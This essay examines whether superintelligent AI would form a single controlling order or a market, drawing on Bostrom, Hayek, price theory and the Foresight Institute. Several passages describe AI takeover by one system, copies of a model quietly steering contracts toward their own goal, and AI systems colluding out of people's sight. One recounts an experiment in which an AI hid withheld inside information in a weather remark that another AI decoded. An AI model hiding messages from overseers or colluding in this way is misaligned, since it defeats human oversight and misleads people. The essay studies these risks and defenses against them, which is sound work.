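# Singleton or Market Order Among Superintelligent AI Systems

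## What a singleton is and what a market order is

Advanced AI systems may one day do most of the work in the economy and make most of its decisions. If they do so as one system with one set of goals, the result would be one form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. If they do so as many parties that own resources and coordinate mainly by voluntary exchange at prices, the result would be a market order. Writers on the long-run future have disagreed for decades about which is more likely and which is better, partly because they use the same words in different senses.

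The AI systems discussed here are superintelligences, or something close. *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2022) repeats Bostrom's 1998 definition of a superintelligence as a mind far better than the most gifted people at nearly everything, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with others. The definition sets a level of performance but doesn't specify how many such intellects there will be or whom they will work for.

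A principal is the person, group or system whose goals an agent acts for and whose resources it spends. *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter from the Foresight Institute in California, defines a principal as any human or program that sends a request to an agent. The principal can hold the agent to the request by choosing which agent to ask, inspecting its internals, limiting its actions, explaining the request, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the effects. Counting programs is therefore a poor way to count the parties in a market. A company that runs ten thousand AI agents is one party if they all spend its money on its goals. A program that owns resources and serves only its own goals is its own principal.

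### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as having an agency at the top whose powers include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

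His examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. They also include a friendly superintelligent machine, if no other entity were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans, and a human mind uploaded to a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world.

Two further examples have no ruler. One is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose it requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can check well enough who complies, the holdouts benefit from adopting it too, and it may become universal. Bostrom counts the code as a singleton if it prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. In the other example, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might converge on fundamentally the same values. Those values and everyone who holds them would then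 form an "agency" in his broad sense.

Convergence on shared values is the example that fits the definition least easily. Shared values can make many agents into one agency only if one agent's success by those values also counts as success for the others. A shared desire to reduce suffering meets this condition. Two families who both believe that one's own family comes first also share a principle, but they may still fight over a field.

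According to Bostrom, a republic, a machine and a moral code could all solve global coordination problems, in which every party would gain if all held back but any party that held back alone would lose out. His examples are arms races, a wasteful race to colonize space, and evolutionary pressure toward outcomes that nobody wants. Bostrom's later paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* describes a singleton as a regime in which the major global coordination or bargaining problems are solved. This test differs slightly from the 2005 definition, because a stupid or indifferent dictator could hold both powers in that definition and still leave many problems unsolved. The two powers are therefore the safer guide to whether a singleton exists.

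A singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide what it does. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might only guarantee security, and people might hardly notice it in their daily lives. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would be rigid and prone to micromanagement, as people often think large bureaucracies are, though some would be.

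Other writers use the word more narrowly than Bostrom does. For Naudé, a singleton is a single artificial superintelligence that dominates the planet. The Foresight Institute uses "AGI singleton" for an artificial general intelligence (one at or above human level across most intellectual tasks) that dominates the world and displaces human civilization as the framework within which intelligence matters. The Institute objects that even the appearance of an imminent takeover by one AI would give rival military powers reason to strike first. This objection is serious for a machine that seizes control, but much weaker for a world federation that states join by consent over a century, which Bostrom's definition also covers.

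### Market orders and multipolar orders

The economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished a market order from an economy in the strict sense. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek 2002), a translation of his 1968 lecture, defines an economy as an arrangement in which someone consciously uses means to serve one uniform hierarchy of ends. A household or a firm can be an economy in this sense. What people call "the economy" of a country is a structure made up of many such units, with no hierarchy of ends of its own. Hayek called this structure a catallaxy, or market order. It serves the goals of all its participants, even when those goals conflict, whereas the members of a true economy must serve its one ranking of goals in all their actions.

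The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* illustrates the point with tin. Nobody decides centrally who should produce tin, who should consume it, or what they should give in return. Some people guess that customers would value tin and bring it to market, and a pattern of production and use develops through bargaining.

Gerken, writing on Hayek's theory, says that coordination can come from above or from interaction among individuals, and that either way the result is a social order, in which people form expectations about what others will do and those expectations prove right often enough. A centrally planned economy and a market order both meet that standard. Hayek also conceded that a market order does not in general ensure that the ends most people consider more important are satisfied before the less important ones. A market order has no overall ranking of ends, so its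 results cannot be added up into a single score. A singleton with one set of goals does have such a ranking, so anyone who compares the two by adding up results has already assumed a kind of ranking that only the singleton has.

A multipolar order is a world with several top-level powers, none able to overrule the rest, whether they trade, fight or do both. The present world of sovereign states is one. "Multipolar" describes who can overrule whom. People often treat it as a synonym for "market", but that word describes how owners of resources deal with each other.

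### Two questions and four combinations

Much of the confusion clears up when we separate the question of how many top-level powers there are from the question of how many separate sets of values resource owners hold. The answer to each can be "one" or "several", regardless of the answer to the other.

| | One set of values owns the resources | Many sets of values own resources |
|---|---|---|
| **One top-level power** | A superintelligent machine that directs all production toward its own goal | A world republic whose citizens hold property and trade |
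| **Several top-level powers** | Copies of one AI with the same goal, each governing its own territory and none able to overrule the others | Sovereign states whose citizens and firms trade across borders |

The world republic shows that a singleton can contain a market. Its citizens can own property even though an agency that controls taxation and territory could take everything back. Most people's property today is in the same position. A citizen of an ordinary state cannot resist that state by force, but she still decides whether to sell her house. Ownership under a singleton is real for as long as the singleton keeps to its rules, and how safe it is depends on the kind of singleton. A singleton that limits itself to security and basic rules, and leaves production and exchange to others, is a single enforcer.

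The combination of several powers with one set of values is probably the least stable of the four. Parties who know that they want the same thing have good reason to pool their command, and Bostrom would call them a singleton as soon as their common values coordinated them. They would stay separate only while some obstacle remained, such as disagreement about the facts or an inability to verify each other's goals.

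Having many owners does not guarantee a market. Two AI-run blocs with different values could each plan all their production internally, and threaten each other but never trade. That order would be multipolar but not a market. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, worried about something like this in his 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. They disagreed sharply about singletons in *Dreams of Autarky* and the posts that followed it, and they seem to have had different alternatives in mind. Without a singleton, Yudkowsky expected many entities, each physically able to attack any other, spending huge amounts on defence and deterrence, with no central system of property rights. He thought Hanson expected a large and diverse population of specialised AI systems that trade knowledge and skills, with the gains spreading through a global economy, though he warned that he might be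 misrepresenting Hanson's view. Both futures are multipolar, but only the one he attributed to Hanson is a market order.

Yudkowsky and Hanson were also closer on singletons than the tone of their debate suggests. Yudkowsky's list of singletons included a federated world government with its own military, and a galactic operating system with a root account that an 80 percent majority of the populace could control. If no AI could improve itself fast enough to take over, he would aim for something like that operating system, set up by uploaded human minds. Such a system could easily have many owners beneath a single top-level power. Hanson agreed that it was not obvious people would reject a singleton if they could choose the kind they wanted, but he was wary of the war that creating one might require.

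### Hard cases

Suppose that a thousand competing firms run a million copies of one AI model between them. If each copy follows its firm's instructions and spends its money accordingly, there are a thousand principals, and the arrangement is a market order even though copies of the same model negotiate both sides of every deal. If the copies care more about some goal of their own and quietly steer contracts toward it, then one set of values directs the resources, even though the firms are legally separate. An outsider would find the two situations hard to tell apart. Similar behaviour would not prove a common purpose, because copies with the same training could make the same mistakes at the same moment without having one. Even copies with a common purpose would not be a singleton unless they could together overrule the states where they run.

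A treaty that binds all AI systems is harder to classify. In an exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky mentioned agreements that the parties would enforce by examining each other's source code or by continuous monitoring. He also noted that one participant might withdraw, build up private advantages and then take over. A treaty that its strongest member can leave at will is therefore an agreement within a multipolar order, however long everybody keeps to it. A treaty that no member or coalition can break, and that governs matters as basic as territory and taxation, has both of the powers that Bostrom requires of a singleton, so it is one even without a central government. A treaty that only bans one weapon lacks the second power, control over such basic matters, even if it is perfectly enforced.

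The treaty leaves ownership open. If members keep their own resources and continue trading under it, the result is a singleton with many owners. They could instead commit all their resources to one objective that gives each member's values a fixed weight. This arrangement, called a goal merger, would leave a single owner.

Bostrom allows that many singletons could coexist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. By the same reasoning, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. Whether something is a singleton therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its internal organization. If two singletons came into contact, they would become two powers in a multipolar order, even if neither changed how it governed itself.

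### Where the dispute came from

Much of the material came from Hanson's work in the 1990s. In 1994 he wrote about brain emulation, which means copying a particular human brain into software that thinks and works as the original would. In 1998 he modelled a race to colonize space that uses up the cosmic commons, the unowned matter and energy that the first arrivals can take. Bostrom made informal remarks about singletons in 2002 and wrote them up in a 2005 note, which cites Hanson's model as a reason to favour having one. He also judged it more likely than not that Earth-originating life will eventually form a singleton, partly by extrapolating the growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. The extrapolation is suggestive at best, and Bostrom himself named cryptography as a technology that could work against some kinds of singleton. Hanson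 and Yudkowsky argued about the issue in 2008. Yudkowsky found a future without a singleton abhorrent, and Hanson replied that announcing a plan for one's AI to take over the world sounded like a declaration of total war. Writers at the Foresight Institute later developed the decentralized side in a paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, and in a book, which Duettmann (2024) presented in a simpler, updated version, *Gaming the Future*. They regard civilization as already a superintelligence, and they would extend its framework of voluntary cooperation to AI systems as they arrive.

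## What prices do, and what a single goal makes unnecessary

Prices in a market do four jobs. They let people calculate trade-offs by putting steel, labour and machine time on one scale. They carry information from people who know about a shortage to people who don't. They give people an incentive to act on that information, because whoever economizes on a scarce good keeps the savings. They settle claims between owners, since a buyer has to give up something the seller will accept. A singleton with one set of goals would have no separate owners to satisfy, but it would still have to choose between uses of scarce resources, so whether it would need prices depends on which job they are doing.

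### Dividing 100 units of compute

Suppose there are 100 units of computing capacity, or compute, and two projects that could use it. The first produces a value of 20√x from x units, and the second produces 10√y from y units. In both, each additional unit adds less value than the one before.

If one owner holds all 100 units and wants the largest total value, the last unit given to each project must add the same amount. Otherwise the owner could gain by moving a unit from one project to the other. A further unit adds about 10/√x to the first project and 5/√y to the second, and these are equal when x is four times y. The owner therefore gives the projects 80 and 20 units, for a total value of 178.9 + 44.7 = 223.6.

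At this split, one more unit of compute would add about 1.12 in either project. This is the shadow price of compute. A shadow price is the gain in a planner's objective from one more unit of a scarce resource. The planner can calculate it without any sale and use it to judge new projects. For example, the owner should give compute to a third project only if that project would return more than 1.12 per unit.

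Suppose two owners run one project each and start with 50 units of compute each. They also have a means of payment that both value, and in those terms the first owner's results are worth 20√x to her and the second's are worth 10√y to him. Without trade they get 141.4 and 70.7, a total of 212.1. The first owner would pay up to 1.41 per unit for a little more compute, and the second would sell a little for anything above 0.71 per unit. At a price of 1.12 per unit, the first wants to buy exactly 30 units and the second wants to sell exactly 30. The first pays about 33.5, and the compute ends up split 80 and 20, as before. Counting the payment, the trade leaves the first owner better off by about 3.9 and the second by about 7.6.

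The single owner used the figure of 1.12 only to compare the projects. For the two owners, it also summed up what each needed to know about the other's project, gave both a reason to move the compute, and divided the gain of 11.5. Efficiency doesn't require that particular division. Any payment between about 26.0 and 37.5 for the 30 units would leave both better off, so they might well haggle. If the first owner had started with all 100 units, the second would have bought 20 for about 22.4, and the split would again have been 80 and 20. Who owned what at the start decides who pays whom, but in this example it doesn't affect where the compute goes.

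The owners can make this trade without agreeing on how much either project matters. One may want to prove theorems and the other to restore coral reefs, but each only has to judge what compute is worth to it relative to the means of payment. If the second owner came to value everything a thousand times more, including both compute and payment, the trade would be the same. The single owner's goal must already include an exchange rate between theorems and reefs, because a plan that maximizes a sum needs a common scale for the things it adds up. If that owner decided to count the second project's results double, the best split would become 50 and 50.

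### Calculating trade-offs

In 1920, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started what became the socialist calculation debate. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) summarizes his argument that genuine market prices for capital goods can't form without private ownership of the means of production, and that without those prices a central planner can't allocate capital goods efficiently.

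The compute example is a counterexample to the strict version of this claim, because the single owner arrives at a figure of 1.12 without a market. Hayek accepted the logical point in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek 1945), where he wrote that if we had all the relevant information, a given system of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". The solution requires the rate at which one good can substitute for another to be the same in all their uses, and the 80 and 20 split meets this condition.

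In 1939, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out how to do such calculations for plans with many constraints. He started from a plywood producer's problem of dividing the time of different machines among different kinds of wood. His method, an early form of linear programming, produces both a plan and a valuation of each scarce resource, called its shadow price.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought computers had made it easy to calculate prices without a market. In the 1930s, he had proposed that a socialist economy find its prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he wrote that his answer to Hayek would now be "so what's the trouble?", since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a pre-electronic computing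 device that was slow, prone to cycles, and might never settle.

Lange also thought that shadow prices could take account of future conditions in a way market prices could not. Present prices reflect present conditions, but a large investment changes incomes, technology and even wants. He therefore wanted planners to set an objective, such as the growth of national income over some period, and calculate future shadow prices from it. He went too far in claiming that the market had never been able to take account of the future, because share prices and long-term contracts reflect guesses about it. But his answer to Mises is sound as long as someone can supply the equations.

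### Carrying information

Hayek doubted that anyone could supply them. The knowledge that would go into the equations is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. Econlib's *Russ and Pete’s Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* reprints his best-known illustration, in which a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world or a source of tin disappears. Users of tin don't need to know which happened, only that tin has become more valuable elsewhere and that they should economize on it.

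Dourado quotes a sentence from Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that compares prices among many people with the subjective values that help one person coordinate the parts of a plan. The comparison suggests that one very large mind, with many parts that know different things, might need something like prices internally.

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, model several agents who must choose one allocation from a list, where each agent knows only its own valuation of every option. The agents may exchange messages under any rules. Nisan and Segal proved that messages which always identify the allocation with the highest total value must also reveal prices that support it. Prices support an allocation if each agent, after paying them, likes that allocation at least as much as any other, and no other allocation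 would bring in more revenue. The prices may differ between agents, and a bundle may cost more or less than the sum of its parts.

The compute example shows why. Suppose that compute comes in whole units and that each project has a manager who knows only that project. To be sure that giving the projects 80 and 20 units is better than giving them 81 and 19, an outsider has to learn that the first project would gain less from another unit (1.115) than the second would lose (1.132). The outsider needs enough information to place a number between these figures, but doesn't need to know either one exactly. Any such number, say 1.12, is a price at which the first manager wouldn't buy another unit and the second wouldn't sell one. The general proof constructs a price of this kind for every agent and every alternative.

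The theorem holds even if all agents are truthful, so it doesn't depend on conflicting interests. It should therefore apply to the parts of a single AI system with one goal, as long as each part has information the others lack. The parts would have to communicate the equivalent of prices, even though they never paid each other. The theorem is also weak evidence for markets, because its prices require no ownership, money or competition, and a planner faces the same communication burden as a market.

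The theorem also assumes that no single mind already knows every valuation, since such a mind could choose the best allocation directly. Adding up valuations assumes that money transfers can compensate the agents, but *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Lindahl Prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2003) states the result for Pareto efficiency, under which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. That standard needs no shared scale of value. The theorem applies only to finding exactly the best allocation, and a good approximation can require much less communication.

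How much communication prices save depends on the goods. When agents value combinations of different, indivisible items, as bidders for radio spectrum do, exact efficiency can require a price for every possible bundle, and 30 items make more than a billion bundles. Nisan and Segal calculated that with 40 items and two bidders, guaranteeing any improvement over selling everything as one lot takes about 16 gigabytes of messages. A computer can send that quickly, but by the same formula 80 items would take more than 13 billion terabytes. These are worst cases. If the items are identical, as units of compute are, a few messages are enough to come very close to the best result.

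Market prices can also fail to reflect what people want. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider AI agents that buy things for people and sometimes misjudge their preferences. These errors don't distort prices if each buyer is small and the errors are independent and average out to zero. But prices may become distorted if many agents favour the same marketplace or a third party manipulates them. If most buyers run on the same few models, their errors could easily fail to be independent.

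### Giving incentives and settling claims

Agents with separate goals may have reason to lie about what they know. Nisan and Segal describe a payment scheme that removes this reason. After the allocation, a designer pays each agent the total value that the others report. Each agent's payoff then equals the total value of the allocation, so they all want the same result. In the compute example, the designer would pay the first owner 44.7 and the second 178.9, for a total subsidy of 223.6, which is as much as the projects are worth. Participation fees can recover the money, but they require more communication. Agents that already share a goal don't need these payments or fees.

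Ownership can provide incentives too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of a café manager who studies her neighbourhood's tastes. She has more reason to do so if she owns the café and its ovens, because she can then profit from what she learns even if negotiations with the franchise company fail. This argument again depends on separate interests, since a manager who shared all of the company's goals and had no others would study local tastes whoever owned the café.

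An AI system may have one official goal that some of its parts don't share. Hadfield and Koh compare specifying an AI's reward to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation. Designers therefore can't be sure what an agent is optimizing. A singleton made of many such agents might still need audits, bonuses, and perhaps internal markets.

Of the jobs that prices do, a single goal most completely removes settling claims, because a single owner has nobody to compensate. Lange thought it a defect of markets that every price change makes some groups richer and others poorer, and that the losers may resist. His objection is reasonable from a planner's point of view, since the 33.5 paid in the compute example produces nothing. But the second owner gave up 30 units that it could have used for its own project, and would not have done so for free. When there are several owners, somebody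 has to settle such claims, either through prices or by changing who owns what at the start, as the second welfare theorem allows.

### The cost of computing an answer

Even a planner with all the facts has to process them. In *The Complexity of Exchange*, Axtell (2005) compared how much computation two models of a market require. In the first, an imaginary auctioneer calculates prices at which supply equals demand for every good at once. The computation can grow faster than any fixed power of the size of the economy, and Axtell concluded that this model is implausible. In the second, agents meet in small temporary groups and trade when they can gain. The number of two-party trades needed grows in proportion to the number of agents times the square of the number of goods, so doubling the number of goods quadruples the number of trades. In a 1999 version of the paper, Axtell described this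 process as a massively parallel computation.

The two procedures produce different results, however. The auctioneer finds one set of prices for everybody. Bilateral trade is assumed to continue until no further trade can help one agent without hurting another, but different pairs trade at different prices, and wealth shifts between agents along the way. Some groups may end up worse off than if they had traded only among themselves. Bilateral trade takes less computation partly because it doesn't have to meet the stricter conditions of the auctioneer's result. The auctioneer's task isn't always hard, either. *Market equilibrium computation*, a reference article, lists special cases for which fast algorithms exist.

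A planner with one goal also has a different problem from the auctioneer's, because it has one objective to maximize and no separate budgets to balance. In the compute example, a few lines of algebra are enough. Problems with many interdependent, indivisible items are much harder, but Nisan and Segal reported in 2006 that software could already solve cases with hundreds of items exactly and cases with thousands nearly exactly. They considered communication the more severe bottleneck in practice. Axtell's result favours distributing the computation, which a single owner could do by having its subsystems exchange resources in pairs, much as his traders do.

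### Whether enough computing power makes planning feasible

Lange admitted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that the market could handle more. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that advanced AI weakens both obstacles Hayek described. It turns local know-how into data that others can copy, and it lets a central decision-maker process more data. They point to the retailer Walmart, which began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. Central managers could then see sales of each item in each store, and they decided what every store would stock.

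Walmart is good evidence that when information moves, decision-making moves with it. But it offers little evidence that planning can replace market prices, because Walmart still bought from suppliers and sold to customers at market prices. Firms have always used instructions internally, and the economist Ronald Coase set out to explain why.

The main reply to the argument from computing power is that the economy grows more complex along with the planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this as a "red queen" scenario, after the character in Lewis Carroll who has to run to stay in the same place: the machines that do the planning also multiply the contingencies to plan for. Their own model helps to show what the reply depends on. A headquarters faces N local assets but can process only K of them. Coordination multiplies the return on a manager's investment by λ, and a manager acting alone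 can achieve a fraction α of the uncoordinated return. If all managers are alike, central ownership is certain to produce more when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 1,000 assets, a capacity of 100 and an α of one half, coordination would have to multiply returns by about 15 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI raises the capacity to 1,000, a factor of about 1.5 is enough. But if AI also raises the number of assets to 10,000, the threshold goes back to about 15. These numbers are only illustrative, because central ownership might still be better below the threshold and the model treats every asset as equally hard to process. The result depends on whether the planner's capacity grows faster than the economy, and faster computers alone don't ensure that it does.

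There is good reason to expect the economy to keep up with the planner. If every firm uses AI as capable as the planner's, the planner would need about as much compute as all the firms together to redo their thinking. Planning is even harder for problems in which every bundle of items matters, because doubling the planner's capacity lets it handle only about one more item.

But a planner with a single goal doesn't have to redo all that thinking. It can leave most decisions to local subsystems and send them shadow prices, as the owner in the compute example could tell both managers to use compute until a further unit adds less than 1.12. Growing complexity is therefore a strong argument against one mind that decides everything, but a much weaker one against a single goal. The same is true of signal delay, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give as a reason even an economy run entirely by AI would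 leave some decisions to local systems. Their example is a Mars rover, which has to act on its own because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. The rover still works toward its controllers' goal.

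## Civilization as a decentralized superintelligence

Hayek argued that a market lets people use knowledge that none of them has in full. In *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann and her co-authors, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson, go further. Their case for treating civilization itself as a superintelligence, which AI systems can join, has five steps:

1. Civilization solves problems that none of its members could solve alone.
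2. Voluntary exchange makes each party better off by its own standards.
3. Civilization relies more and more on voluntary exchange, so it is a superintelligence roughly aligned with human interests.
4. AI systems can join it, much as people and institutions do now.
5. A framework of rules in which many parties hold each other in check is therefore safer than a ruler designed to have good values.

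They offer much of this as a rule of thumb, so an occasional exception doesn't refute it. A harder problem is that the evidence comes from a world where people did the work, while the conclusion is about one where AI systems do most of it.

### Problems that no member could solve

In *Skim the Manual*, Duettmann (2025) uses a test of intelligence from the Agoric Papers, essays that Miller and the engineer Eric Drexler wrote in the 1980s about markets among computer programs. In the test, someone passes problems through a window in a box and offers rewards for solving them. A box of algae and fish can turn light into chemical energy and do little else. A box containing an intelligent person can solve many more problems, and one containing an industrial civilization can solve vastly more.

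Duettmann's main illustration is the pencil. Thousands of people in different countries help make one, and none of them knows how to make the whole thing. They manage because each deals with the others through a narrow interface, like the counter at a post office. The customer doesn't need to know about the delivery company's aircraft and barcodes, and the clerk doesn't need to know that the parcel is a birthday present. She points out that people would need such interfaces even if they all wanted to help each other, because they still wouldn't know how.

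*Superminds Test* (2026) gives a formal definition that fits the pencil. If fᵢ is what member i achieves alone on some problem, and g is what the group achieves under a given structure of interaction, the group is collectively intelligent when

g > max fᵢ.

A million agents that never read each other's output remain separate, however capable each one is. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) explains why better members may not help. A stronger reasoner can compute more from the information it receives, but institutions determine what information the group has to work with. The definition also requires a common scale for results, which is easy to find for pencils, but Hayek's market order has no such scale for all its results together.

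In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply a similar idea to networks of AI agents. They propose that human-level general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents with complementary skills. For example, several agents could produce a full financial analysis together, even if no single agent could, if they had standard protocols for exchanging messages and using tools.

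*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) treats such collectives as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. By its standard, an artificial superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. Civilization easily outperforms any one person, but it's less obvious that a market would outperform a team like that, since market participants often solve such problems by hiring such a team.

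Genewein and colleagues also describe two ways to organize the collective. In one, agents trade through auctions and prices. In the other, copies of a single agent share information so quickly that a central planner can steer them all, and an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. They expect the best form to depend on the situation. Their work supports the idea that a network can be superintelligent, but it doesn't show that the network must be a market.

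A collective may solve problems without having goals, which makes it odd to call it aligned. The Foresight Institute accepts that civilization has no utility function, a single measure of success to maximize, and considers this an advantage. Civilization instead has a tropism, a tendency in one direction, like a plant's tendency to grow toward light. Calling civilization "aligned" then means only that the results tend to suit the people involved.

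This reply is coherent, but it makes alignment depend on who those people are. In the box test, someone outside chooses the problems and supplies the rewards, as paying customers do in an economy. If AI systems with their own goals came to earn most of the income, the same network could get steadily better at solving those systems' problems without any change in its rules.

The parts of a network can have goals even if the whole has none. But Genewein and colleagues suggest that fully automated corporations could become "group agents" with beliefs and motives different from those of their members. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the related worry that simple AI systems might form a "super-agent" that nobody intended.

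### Voluntary exchange and third parties

The Foresight Institute's *OVERVIEW* defines a voluntary action as one that depends only on a player's internal logic, so that the player is free to refuse. People usually agree only to what they expect will benefit them, so voluntary interactions tend to be "Pareto-preferred", making at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

However, the definition of "Pareto-preferred" covers everybody, not just the parties who consent to a deal. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a direct reply to the book, gives the example of waste heat. Every AI system gives off some heat, and enough of them could make the Earth too hot for much biological life, even though each purchase of electricity and computer time might be voluntary.

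It can also be unclear what counts as voluntary. Some Amish communities object to bright colours on their buggies, while governments want to require orange safety triangles. Bayesian Investor suggests that whether the rule coerces the Amish or protects other drivers from them may depend on whether roads are property or a commons. Voluntary exchange can't settle every question of this kind, because people have to know what they own before they can trade it.

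Duettmann grants that some situations warrant a breach of the voluntary principle, but she worries that exceptions multiply. She cites a 1976 US provision for emergency powers, under which 35 emergencies were still active in 2020. She also argues that people can often reach the same result voluntarily. Both are good reasons to be wary of exceptions, but they don't help to decide which harms to third parties justify one.

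### The historical record

The claim that civilization serves people rests largely on how much life has improved. Around 1820, nine in ten people lived on less than $1.90 a day, and by 2015 only about one in ten did. Duettmann adds that fewer children die, that almost everyone in most countries can read, and that violent deaths have fallen over the long run, though not steadily.

Voluntary exchange surely produced much of this, but governments also built sewers with tax money and made children go to school. Even some of Duettmann's examples depend on force. She admires the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, because it obliged guarantor powers to keep the peace by defending the settlement, with war if necessary, against anyone who broke it.

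Part of her reply to this kind of objection is that as people gain more from cooperation, they have more reason to support the rules that make it possible. Someone who weakens the rules in order to cheat also makes it easier for everyone else to cheat. Similarly, she thinks the US Constitution is stable because each political faction would like to rewrite it but fears what its opponents would write.

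She also argues that voluntary reforms do less harm when they fail. If somebody starts an alternative to university and it is worse, the universities are still there. A government that abolished them might discover too late that they did something useful that nobody had understood. This is a strong argument for trying voluntary reforms first. It doesn't show that civilization would have done as well without coercion, so civilization's record is better evidence for markets combined with governments than for voluntary exchange alone.

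### Admitting AI systems

The Foresight Institute expects AI systems to sell services to people and to each other, and it thinks their goals needn't worry us as long as the systems can pursue them only through voluntary cooperation. An AI that wants more resources would then have to offer something in return. The Institute also expects AI systems' goals to change as they specialize, so rules that work for many different goals would be more useful than checking at the start that an AI has the right ones.

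Drexler's version depends less on AI systems having goals of their own. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as one that delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a simple case in which one service models the world, another plans and a third makes decisions. Together they can be very capable, though each pursues only a short-term goal.

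In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI services could eventually cover almost every task, including developing new services. AI could then improve rapidly without any single agent rewriting itself. He denies that a system of services is equivalent to one agent maximizing a utility function, even if each service is rational. People would remain the principals, and the services wouldn't need to own anything. But he also warns that these services could empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent.

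*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Many readers had pictured a separate model trained from scratch for each task. A shared model can still deliver bounded services, but services built on it may have the same flaws, which would make them less useful as checks on one another.

In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat reports that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), thinks people should treat some advanced AI systems more like citizens than tools. He would not include self-driving cars, for example. People with different goals manage to live together, and Sutton thinks people and AI systems could do the same. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he sees many calls for AI safety as calls for centralized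 control, which could become authoritarian and stifle cooperation.

Sutton's alternative is "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to mutual benefit. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* notes that he concedes humans are often bad at it. He wants a world in which AI systems find it rational to cooperate, but somebody has to penalize cheating enough to make cooperation rational. He also promises people less than the Foresight Institute does. Since he regards AI as the next step in the universe's development and possibly as humanity's successor, he could count the result as a success even if people came to matter much less.

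All these versions need some way to stop AI systems from abusing or deceiving others. Checks between humans work partly because nobody is much stronger than everyone else and most people are poor liars. The Foresight Institute concedes that voluntary cooperation could break down if one entity grew nearly as large as the rest of the world. It also calls an unlimited ability to fake one's motives "frightening", because limits on faking account for much of civilization's stability.

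The Institute describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues that shows how such deception might work. The researchers gave an AI negative inside information about Microsoft and told it not to disclose the information, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. A human reader would probably miss the hint, but another AI understood it and changed its recommendation.

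Bayesian Investor also sees a problem in how well AI systems may cooperate with each other. They might exchange their internal representations directly, whereas people have to put complicated ideas into words. Cats are good at getting people to feed them and take them to the vet, but people also coordinate to spay cats, and cats have no say in that decision. AI systems could keep each other in check and still leave people in much the same position as cats.

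Drexler proposes several ways to prevent collusion. Developers could have diverse systems compete to propose answers and other diverse systems criticize the answers, so that one honest critic could expose a deception. They could also reset a system's memory between tasks and tell it only what it needs to know. Bayesian Investor thinks the burden is bearable but doubts that typical developers would accept it unless people were widely worried about collusion. He gives these methods a 50 percent chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution. This is only a personal guess, but it's much less reassuring than the claim that civilization can admit AI systems much as it admits people.

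### Rules instead of a ruler

The Foresight Institute uses a software analogy to explain what it means by a framework. Programmers usually build a large system from many specialized components rather than one block of code that contains all the system's knowledge. The components send each other requests, and each responds according to its own logic. The operating system's core, or kernel, controls which memory and devices each program can use. The Institute's model is seL4, a very small kernel with a mathematical proof of security. It enforces a few simple rules and leaves the specialized knowledge to the programs.

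The US Constitution is its political analogy. The framers sought to reduce the risk of tyranny rather than design the best possible government, so they gave each official only the power needed for the job and set institutions against each other, accepting slower government as a result. The Institute suggests that James Madison, one of the framers, saw large institutions as superintelligences whose values might not match those of the people under them. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) makes a similar case for AI institutions with defined roles, like those in a courtroom, and concludes that "power must check power".

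Both analogies fit a singleton at least as well as a multipolar order. No program running on seL4 can overrule the kernel. The branches of the US government check each other, but together they form one government that no citizen or state can overrule. Both analogies therefore describe many parties working under a single enforcer. The Institute could reply that the shared core should be as small as possible and contain no goals, but someone still has to build it, and every party has to trust it.

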